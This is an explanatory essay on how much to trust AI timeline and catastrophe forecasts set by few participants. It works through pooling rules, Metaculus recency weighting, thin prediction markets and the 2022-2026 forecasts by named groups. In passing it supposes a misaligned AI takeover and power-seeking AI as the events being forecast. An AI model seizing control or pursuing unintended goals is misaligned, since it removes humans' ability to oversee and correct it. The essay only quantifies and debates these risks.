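# How Much to Trust AI Forecasts Set by Very Few Participants

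## How a few people's judgements become one published number

Forecasts about advanced AI mostly reach the public as single figures, such as a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a percentage chance of some disaster. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each forecasting question sets its own test for it. In October 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed 8 November 2030 as the central date for the first general AI system, and a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Both figures are *aggregates*, numbers that a formula produces from the separate judgements of the people who took part. How much trust an aggregate deserves depends partly on how many people's judgements went into it, and the headcount shown beside it is a poor guide to how many did.

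### Pools and markets

In a *forecaster pool*, people state probabilities directly. One might say 40% and another 10%, and the organiser combines the answers. A research group may pick a panel of a dozen people, or the pool may be open, as on Metaculus, where anyone can sign up and nobody stakes money, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*.

In a *prediction market* nobody has to state a probability at all. People trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the usual reading of the price: $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. The reason is that anyone who thinks the true chance is 45% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract bought at 30, and so has a motive to buy. The buying pushes the price up until people stop finding the contract cheap. (This leaves out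 fees, and the interest lost while money sits in the bet, which is one reason for the "about".)

Each trade needs somebody on the other side, and the classic way to arrange this is an *order book*. One trader might offer to buy ten contracts at 28 cents while another offers to sell ten at 36, and a trade happens only when somebody accepts an offer. The market then publishes the price of the latest trade, or perhaps the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. With thousands of traders, those two figures hardly differ. With six, the gap between the offers may be 8 cents or 30, and the latest trade may be a month old. If the market publishes that trade's price, the probability it shows is what two people agreed on last month.

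An *automated market maker* is a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula, so a trader doesn't need a second person to trade with. Buying a contract raises the price, and selling one lowers it. Atanasov and colleagues explain that the economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, for thin markets (those with few traders or little money on offer). If the price is 30 cents and a lone trader thinks the probability is 45%, the trader can buy until the price reaches 45 cents, at a cost that depends on the formula's settings. The published number then stays at 45% until somebody else trades.

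A pool has an explicit rule for how much each person counts, while a market weights people by how much money they are willing to put in. One trader with a large stake can therefore count for more than ten with small stakes.

### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

After a question's *resolution*, the official decision on how it came out, pools and markets face the same yardsticks. The commonest is the *Brier score*: the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't", averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. (Atanasov and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, because it adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and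 for "no". That doubles every figure on a yes-or-no question, so Brier scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

The Brier score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. For someone who believes 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of awarding each forecaster the probability they put on the correct outcome. Higher is better under that rule, and the same person would do best by claiming 100%, for an expected 0.70 against 0.58 for stating 70%. Prizes can undermine even a proper score. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) point out in *Kairosis* that the incentive to be honest can fail when the prize goes only to the overall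 winner. A forecaster may then gain more from a long shot than from a good estimate.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone puts 70% on each of ten events and seven happen, they are perfectly calibrated at the 70% level. If four happen, they look overconfident, though with only ten events some of the gap could be luck. Good calibration doesn't require much insight. If thirty of a hundred questions resolve "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help identify which thirty.

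Metaculus reports that events that its aggregate forecast puts at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. That record can only include questions with known outcomes. It does not yet include forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and it cannot include forecasts of extinction five years after AGI until at least five years after AGI arrives.

### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three people put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 5% and 40%. The *mean*, their sum divided by three, is about 15%. The *median*, the middle forecast, is 5%.

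The *geometric mean of odds* combines the forecasts as odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its not happening. The three forecasts become 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60, or about 0.010, 0.053 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.071, which converts back to a probability of about 7% (0.071 divided by 1.071). Averaging the *log-odds*, the natural logarithms of those odds, gives the same answer. The log-odds are −4.60, −2.94 and −0.41, and their average of −2.65 converts to about 7%.

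So the same three people yield 15%, 5% or 7%, depending on a choice that a press report is unlikely to mention. Small changes in the group make things worse:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 1%, 5% (the third person drops out) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 1%, 5%, 40%, 40% (a fourth person joins) | 21.5% | 22.5% | 11.0% |

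With three forecasters, the mean depends mostly on the highest forecast and barely changes if the lowest is 0.1% instead of 1%. That same change halves the geometric mean of odds. It leaves the median where it was, but adding a fourth forecaster raises the median from 5% to 22.5%. The three rules also disagree in a large crowd with lopsided opinions, but there one person joining or leaving rarely changes any of the results much.

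Which rule is right depends on why one thinks the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of two experts, one at 10% and one at 1%. The mean is 5.5%, while averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and the listener can't tell which, 5.5% is the correct answer, because it is half of 10% plus half of 1%. The advantage of averaging log odds is in how it handles news. If everyone agrees on how strong the news is as evidence, it shifts every forecaster's log odds by the same amount, so the group reaches the same number whether it pools before or after taking in the news. This is not true of the mean. Neither argument settles which rule to use for AI risk, where some of the disagreement is about evidence and some is about whose whole picture of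 the problem is correct.

### Why recent forecasts count for more

On a question that stays open for years, old forecasts become outdated. Hassoun and colleagues describe two existing ways to handle this. One shrinks a forecast's weight exponentially as it ages, and the other keeps only the latest 20% of forecasts, which would leave six out of thirty. Their own method looks for the last shift in opinion. They tried it on a 2017 Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019, and it identified a probable shift in early August. Forecasts made after that shift got weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones got less than 0.25.

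Metaculus uses a weighted median. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the k-th a weight proportional to e^√k. The aggregate is the probability with half of the total weight on either side of it. The weight rises slowly from one forecast to the next, but in a long list the newest forecasts weigh far more than the oldest. With 1,700 forecasts, the latest 55 or so carry half the weight. With 168, the latest 16 do. In October 2026, Metaculus showed 14 forecasters for a question on infectious disease after AGI. With 14 forecasts, the latest four carry slightly more than half the weight, and the newest alone carries a sixth.

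As a rough guide, if a question has n forecasters, about √n people have to enter or update a forecast under this rule before the published number changes substantially. With 1,700 forecasters, that is about 41 people.

As a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, "latest" refers to the order in which forecasts were made, not to how recent they are. On a busy question, the latest 55 forecasts might all be from this month, while on a neglected one the newest forecast might be two years old and still carry the most weight. Metaculus now limits the problem by automatically withdrawing forecasts, by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. On a question that runs for thirty years, that takes three years.

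In a small group, one person's withdrawal can shift the aggregate. In an example on Metaculus' help page, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the aggregate is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the aggregate falls to 50%, although neither of the others has changed their forecast.

### Who is behind today's number

The "number of forecasters" can therefore mean everyone who has ever made a forecast or trade, those who have done so recently, or those whose entries or money hold the published number where it is today. The last group can be much smaller than the other two.

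Participation is usually very uneven. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) has data from a Metaculus tournament in which 47 people made 471 predictions, an average of about ten each, but the median participant made only three. Metaculus keeps just one forecast per person, which prevents frequent forecasters from being counted many times. But it gives recent forecasts more weight, so people who update often still have more influence on the published number.

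The Metaculus employee who made the point about the queue also measured how much one forecaster can affect the aggregate's accuracy. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* recomputed the aggregate with one person left out and compared Brier scores. More than 90% of the time, leaving somebody out changed the score by no more than 2%. The effects were larger on questions with few forecasters, but even with over a hundred, one person could sometimes improve or worsen the score by 5 to 10%. People who entered the current aggregate as their own forecast could also have a sizeable effect, probably because they made the median slower to move when later forecasters disagreed. The analysis was exploratory, without statistical tests, and covered questions that had already resolved, but the mechanism is arithmetic and would work the same way on a question about 2050.

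In a market, the gap between the headcount and the active group can be even wider. Of sixty listed traders, fifty may have placed one small bet in the first week and never come back. Today's price then depends on the last person to trade, and on whether anyone who disagrees is still paying attention and has money to bet.

"Very few participants" here means up to a few dozen *active* ones. A participant is active if they have a current forecast that carries real weight, or if they would still trade in response to a price change. A panel of eleven clearly qualifies, as does a market with two hundred past traders but only five current ones. A Metaculus question with 1,700 standing forecasts is a borderline case. The latest 55 carry half the weight and the older ones share the other half, so the published number reflects more than 55 forecasts but far fewer than 1,700 equally weighted ones. The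 effective number is lower still if many of the forecasters rely on the same information.

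## How many people stand behind the best-known AI risk and timeline forecasts

Many of the percentages people quote for the risk of an AI catastrophe come from four exercises held in 2022 and 2023. Most of the answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and participants in the largest exercise stopped updating their answers a month before that.

### Four groups from 2022 and 2023

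Samotsvety is a small forecasting team that recruited most of its members for their records on public forecasting sites. In September 2022, eleven of them answered five questions about AI. Their best-known forecast is a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended take control from humanity. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine. Including those two would have raised the result only to about 27%, because they nearly cancel out on the log-odds scale.

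In the same month, the company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review a report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions of about a year or less. Carlsmith had split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and put the overall probability at 5%. The superforecasters' median was 0.3%. Their answers ranged from practically zero to 15%, except for one person's answer of "20% or around 0%". The person who answered 15% had given probabilities for the six steps that multiply to 0.4%. The difference may have been deliberate, since multiplying many guesses can give too low a result, but it makes the top of the range look rather unreliable. By May 2023, after a team discussion and with more superforecasters taking part, the median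 was 1%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was far larger, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them gave 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament.

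Far fewer than the total of 169 participants answered the questions about when advanced AI will arrive. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports that five AI experts and 27 to 32 superforecasters, depending on the year in question, forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The experts' median for 2050 was 46%, which is one person's forecast because the median of five answers is the third-highest. The superforecasters' median was 20.5%.

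One result suggests that a forecast from five people can differ greatly from a larger group's. The tournament organisers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, then repeated the question in a later survey. The median forecast was 25% among five AI experts in the tournament and 5% among 23 in the survey. Among superforecasters, it barely changed, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The question's wording was the same both times, but the survey had neither the tournament's incentives nor its teamwork, so the larger sample may not fully explain the experts' drop.

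In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts, whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers picked people who already held very low or very high estimates, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how common either view is.

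| Group and date | People | Event | Headline (lowest and highest answer, where known) | Pooling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% (3–91.5%) | Geometric mean of odds, without the two extremes |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% (4–98%) | Same |
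| Good Judgment, September 2022 | 21 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.3% (about 0–15%, and one "20% or around 0%") | Median |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | The earlier panel and others | Same | 1% | Median |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, October 2022 | 169 in the whole tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Median of each group |
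| Rosenberg and colleagues, May 2023 | 11 and 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) | Median of each group |

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Five people wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and the source of one of the best-known dates in the field. In a November 2025 note, they explain that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. A person can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still think AGI probably won't arrive before 2030.

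The team's later updates mostly give individual forecasts instead of a pooled one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened the timelines slightly.

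On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues made a large revision to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The six now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This harder milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their biggest single reason for the revision was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

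The three forecasts are about different things, so the years alone don't show that the team went back and forth. The first, 2027, is a most likely year for AGI. The second, mid-2028, is one person's median for automated coding, and the third, 2027 again, is a shared expectation about automated research. The last change is larger than the years suggest, because the date moved earlier while the milestone became harder.

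Forecasts can also share contributors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, identifies Lifland, one of the five people behind *AI 2027*, as a leader of Samotsvety. Adding Samotsvety's eleven people to those five would therefore count at least one person twice.

### Metaculus: two big questions and many small ones

By October 2026, about 1,900 people had contributed to Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system, which then stood at November 2030. The middle 50% of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question on a "weakly general" system had 1,800 forecasters and a central date of September 2027.

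A year earlier, with 1,800 forecasters, Metaculus's date for the general system was June 2033. Over that year, the number of forecasters rose by about a hundred and the date moved by more than two and a half years. Because recent forecasts get the most weight, the date can move that far without all 1,900 people changing their minds.

The questions about life after AGI had far fewer forecasters. The one on human extinction within five years had 168, but most of the others had fewer than 50. For example, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI, 39.7%, comes from 28 people, and the latest six carry slightly more than half the weight.

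### Markets

The real-money markets on AGI are mostly about what OpenAI will announce. One Polymarket contract pays if the company announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. In June 2026, Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* listed 504 traders and $78,000 in total trades, with the price at about 12 cents. The latest 25 entries in the trading record covered six days, came from only ten accounts and totaled less than $300. The market had about $9,100 of liquidity, which is roughly the money available in open offers. The same contract for 2025 had drawn about 1,000 traders and $358,000, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*.

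More money has changed hands on Kalshi. Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* shows about $810,000 in trades by June 2026, across several deadlines for OpenAI to achieve AGI. This total counts a contract again each time somebody resells it, so less money is at stake on any one day. Prices in June 2026 implied a 46% chance before 2030 and a 29% chance before 2028. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, AGI counts as achieved only if OpenAI itself announces it.

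These prices are therefore not probabilities of AGI. OpenAI could announce AGI for commercial reasons when few others agree, or it could reach AGI and call it something else. If Anthropic or Google reached AGI first, the contracts would pay nothing unless OpenAI made its own announcement in time.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* uses the Metaculus question's criteria. It had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036. The Information reported a similar forecast from Manifold, with even odds of arrival before or after 2036. But the expected year is a mean, and the market's range runs to 2100, so a modest chance of very late arrival makes it later. The traders' mean could be several years later than the Metaculus median even if they agreed completely with the Metaculus crowd.

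| Forecast and date | Participants | Event | Published number (middle half, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 6 authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 1,900 | First general AI system | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 1,800 | First weakly general AI system | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) |
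| Metaculus, October 2026 | 41 | World population five years after AGI | 8.79 billion (8.4–9.28 billion) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 35 | World economic growth five years after AGI | 7.4% a year (3.4–11.6%) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 28 | US employment rate five years after AGI | 39.7% (17.7–55.6%) |
| Polymarket, from Struct, June 2026 | 504 traders, $78,000 traded | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | About 12% |
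| Kalshi, from Solflare, June 2026 | $810,000 traded | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 46% |

### When the wording explains the gap

The same people can seem to hold very different views depending on how the question is defined. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The same 78 gave 3.8% for "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. During the tournament, 32 to 34 superforecasters had put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" by 2060, where the system only had to pass four tests. A writer could quote any of these three figures as superforecasters' view on AGI.

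Good Judgment's May 2023 panel gave two probabilities of catastrophe, 1% and 6%. The 1% is the chance that all of Carlsmith's steps come true by 2070. The 6% is the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the chance of both AGI by then and a catastrophe by 2200 is roughly 2.4%. The later deadline and looser wording could explain the remaining gap between 2.4% and 1%.

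The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group shrinks further when the forecasts cover a longer period and more outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Much of their dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was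 2450.

Definitions are also easy to mix up. 80,000 Hours compares the Metaculus date for general AI with that of the tournament's superforecasters and treats the two definitions as the same. Three of the four tests are roughly the same: a long conversation in which judges try to expose the machine, broad knowledge, and programming. According to Longterm Wiki, the fourth test on Metaculus is for a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In the tournament's version, the AI had to learn an old video game instead. That was probably easier, which makes the superforecasters' late date of 2060 look more cautious than the comparison suggests. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040 for the system with the robot test and 2028 for the weaker one. The difference in wording therefore moved the Metaculus date by about twelve years, but it can't explain why the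 superforecasters' date was twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd's for what was probably an easier task.

A forecast can also shift because the forecasters changed their definition. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, using an economic definition. By January 2023 the team gave it a 31% chance by 2030, but now defined AGI by whether an AI could pass for a highly capable human in conversation. Some of the shift may also reflect a real change of view, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

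Some gaps between forecasts are due to who made them. Samotsvety's 2022 AGI question had nearly the same wording as the one in the survey after the tournament, and the two were answered within months of each other. Samotsvety's eleven forecasters gave a 32% chance of AGI by about 2042, while the 78 superforecasters gave 13% by 2070, even though their deadline was almost three decades later. The two groups that estimated the chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 also differed widely, with Samotsvety at 38% and Good Judgment's panel at 6%. Good Judgment's version counted only a loss of control over AGI and had a deadline of 2200, but those two differences probably don't explain a sixfold gap.

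## Three views on how much weight these forecasts deserve

People who argue about how much weight a figure like Samotsvety's 38% or Good Judgment's 6% deserves mostly give one of three answers. The *selection view* is that a few well-chosen people who have studied a question beat a large casual crowd. The *discount view* is that a number set by only a few people deserves much less weight, because one person's error, motive or money can decide it. The *no-record view* is that headcount is the wrong test for questions about AI years from now, because no crowd of any size has a track record on them.

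### Choosing the right few

Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts for Samotsvety in September 2022, published them with a ranking of the AI risk forecasts he gives most weight:

1. individuals with great judgement who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on AI timelines
2. Samotsvety's own aggregates
3. an aggregate of superforecasters
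4. individual AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent much time forecasting the risk (he was least sure about these, and could see them as high as second)
5. everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers, which get "little weight"

This is nearly the reverse of ranking by headcount. Lifland's main complaint about Metaculus was that it encourages shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also objected that it doesn't select forecasters for their track records. He thought most AI researchers don't see it as their job to work out what very powerful AI would do. In the comments on Samotsvety's forecasts, he added that researchers in an earlier survey had given very different answers for human-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour, although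 the two milestones sound similar.

On this view, a good record isn't enough if the forecaster hasn't spent enough time on the question. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 each. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree.

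In January 2023, staff at the research organisation Epoch AI made a similar judgement numerically, weighting five forecasts of AI timelines by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on the problem. Samotsvety's eight forecasters got 0.40, Metaculus's 314 got 0.23, and a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers got 0.08. Cotra alone got 0.17, about twice as much as all 738 researchers. Each member of Samotsvety counted for roughly 460 times as much as each researcher in the survey. The weights were based on the staff's impressions, since nobody could yet score any of the forecasts.

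People who hold this view accept that a small group loses some diversity. One superforecaster who commented on Samotsvety's post noted that the team lacked the variety of Metaculus and Good Judgment and their more sophisticated ways of combining answers, but thought these mattered less than more effort from well-calibrated people.

Lifland had ranked his own team second and admitted to bias in doing so. He placed it above superforecasters partly because they had got a Covid question badly wrong. Another commenter objected, and Lifland agreed, that it is easy to find a bad miss by any group after the fact and that a fair comparison would choose the questions beforehand.

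The effort forecasters put in also doesn't settle which small group to believe. Most of Samotsvety's members had read Carlsmith's report, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and they had discussed it over a few weekly meetings. Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed the same report and gave far lower forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics barely changed their forecasts after a median of 80 hours' work.

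### When one person can decide the number

In July 2003, the research agency of the US Defense Department proposed a market on political events, where people could in effect have bet on an attack by North Korea or the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The economist Joseph Stiglitz attacked the idea in the *Los Angeles Times*. In *Terrorism*, Stiglitz (2003) accepted that markets can predict well when many participants each bring some information, such as farmers who know about their own crops or voters who know how their friends will vote. He expected markets to do badly when they have few participants and are easy to manipulate, or when some participants know far more than the rest.

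Stiglitz thought the proposal faced a dilemma. If trading was anonymous, somebody could manipulate the price and create a false sense of security or a false alarm, particularly with few participants. If it wasn't anonymous, anyone who knew of a plot would be reluctant to trade on it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that the planned market would not have let people bet on where or when terrorists would strike, but accepts that the concern may be valid in general. Stiglitz's point about unequal information fits the markets on an AGI announcement by OpenAI particularly well, because the company's staff know far more than anyone else about what it plans to announce.

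Later complaints are mostly about people who quote such prices without checking how many traders are behind them. In March 2026, the pseudonymous Eye You gave several examples in *PSA*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One was a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026, which Scott Alexander had quoted to tens of thousands of readers. Moving the price from 90% to 75% would have cost $59, or $370 after counting offers on both sides of the market. On a Kalshi contract that another blogger had quoted, the offers to buy and sell were so far apart that the quoted chance could jump by 20% or more depending only on whether the latest trader bought or sold.

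A small forecaster pool has a similar weakness even though nobody stakes money. Suppose eleven people's forecasts, combined using the geometric mean of odds, give 25%. If one person changes their answer from 50% to 1%, the aggregate falls to 18%. With a thousand equally weighted people, it would fall only to 24.9%. That person may have made a mistake, had a new insight, or wanted the published number to look reassuring, and a reader who sees only the aggregate can't tell which.

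Large sums of money don't guarantee a crowd either. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus suggests that some high-volume markets may have only a few traders, each betting thousands of dollars, and remarks that the wisdom of crowds "does require a crowd". The essay describes dozens of AI markets with $25 million in trades as too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, partly because of the questions they cover. Some Kalshi contracts, for instance, are about which AI will rank best this week on a site where users vote. Risk.net, in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, reports that trading in contracts on financial and economic events is patchy, despite the two platforms' combined total of nearly $100 billion in trades.

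Other critics object to the word "chance". Santa Clara University's *The media needs to dig deeper into the value claims* argues that news reports mislead people when they present a price as a probability, and suggests "wealth-weighted belief" as a possible alternative. CJR's *A bet is not a poll* includes the related worry that a price reflects the conventional wisdom of the kind of people who bet on elections. Both problems can also arise in markets with many traders, but a market with few is less likely to include someone with different beliefs and enough money to move the price.

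Defenders of small markets reply that moving a price is much cheaper than holding it at the new level. A commenter on *PSA* gave the example of a Kalshi contract on colonising Mars by 2050, where about $500 would briefly push the price to 85%. The commenter guessed that holding it there for more than a few hours would cost millions. Another argument is that if a small minority of traders sets the price even in busy markets, a thin market can do well as long as it has that minority.

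### When nobody has a record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) see no good reason to trust published probabilities of AI catastrophe, however many people contribute to them. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but human extinction from AI has no close precedent. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, which is partly how scientists estimate asteroid risk, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions. But few people would accept an excellent record of predicting elections as a reason to believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year.

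Pooling more forecasts reduces the errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is such a bias, because they think people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a mathematical argument about very small probabilities. They compare two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, that forecaster's answer is 10,000 times too high, but it adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score. If true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is affected. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. The number is so large partly because they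 assume the two answer different questions, so the effect of luck is much larger than the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough. That is still far more than any human forecaster has answered, so we can't tell from a superforecaster's good scores whether 0.38% is too high or too low.

*Prediction markets are somewhat overrated within EA* (effective altruism) points out that people who bet on extinction can never collect, even if they are right. The price in an extinction market will therefore lean towards survival, however many people trade in it.

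Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to expressing the risk as a single number. He gives the example of a die with only three sides seen so far, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness in the roll. A forecast of 25% might come from someone with strong evidence on both sides, or from someone with almost no evidence who leans slightly towards safety. Averaging many such forecasts also hides the difference.

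Even the people at the top of Lifland's ranking claim little precision. According to a comment on Samotsvety's post, Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Lifland put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35% but thought he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more reflection.

The no-record view is weaker for questions that resolve soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, is evidence of skill at predicting the next ones. They even agreed with a Metaculus forecast, made by over 1,300 people, that there was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. But they thought the question was a poor guide for policy because it defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

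One reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), written while Hickman worked at Metaculus, defends probabilities even for unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman points out that this claim also rests on a model of the future, so it is fair to ask "by how much?" Hickman also recalls the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when published commentary pointed both ways. Metaculus's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on the 24th. This is a good example of an aggregate forecast outperforming commentary, but the answer came within weeks and wars have many precedents.

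People in online debates about the Metaculus dates often make the more modest argument that someone who knows little about AI has to rely on something, and that an aggregate from people trying to be accurate is probably better than a social media feed or an opinion column. Critics answer that aggregating helps only if the forecasters have some real information, because the average of a thousand guesses about something unknowable is still a guess.

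Alexander took a middle position. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament's much lower forecasts didn't persuade him because he thought the sceptics' arguments were poor. But he wants vaccine sceptics to trust experts, and it seemed hypocritical to ignore a panel of experts himself. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still many times higher than either group's median in the tournament.

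### Five questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement depends on five factual questions. The last matters most for the selection view, because its supporters choose forecasters largely by their short-term records.

| Question | Selection view needs | Discount view needs | No-record view needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a forecast improve as more people contribute to it? | Only slightly after the first handful, and less than it would from choosing better people | Yes, well beyond a few dozen people | Either answer, since the evidence comes from other kinds of question |
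| How well do thinly traded markets predict? | About as well as busy ones, if the few traders are well informed | Clearly worse than busy ones | Either answer, for the same reason |
| Can one trader move a thin market's price and keep it there? | No, because informed traders soon correct it | Yes, for long enough to mislead people | Either answer |
| Are the forecasters' judgements independent? | Mostly, even within a small, carefully chosen group | More so in large crowds than in small groups | No, because even large crowds share the same biases |
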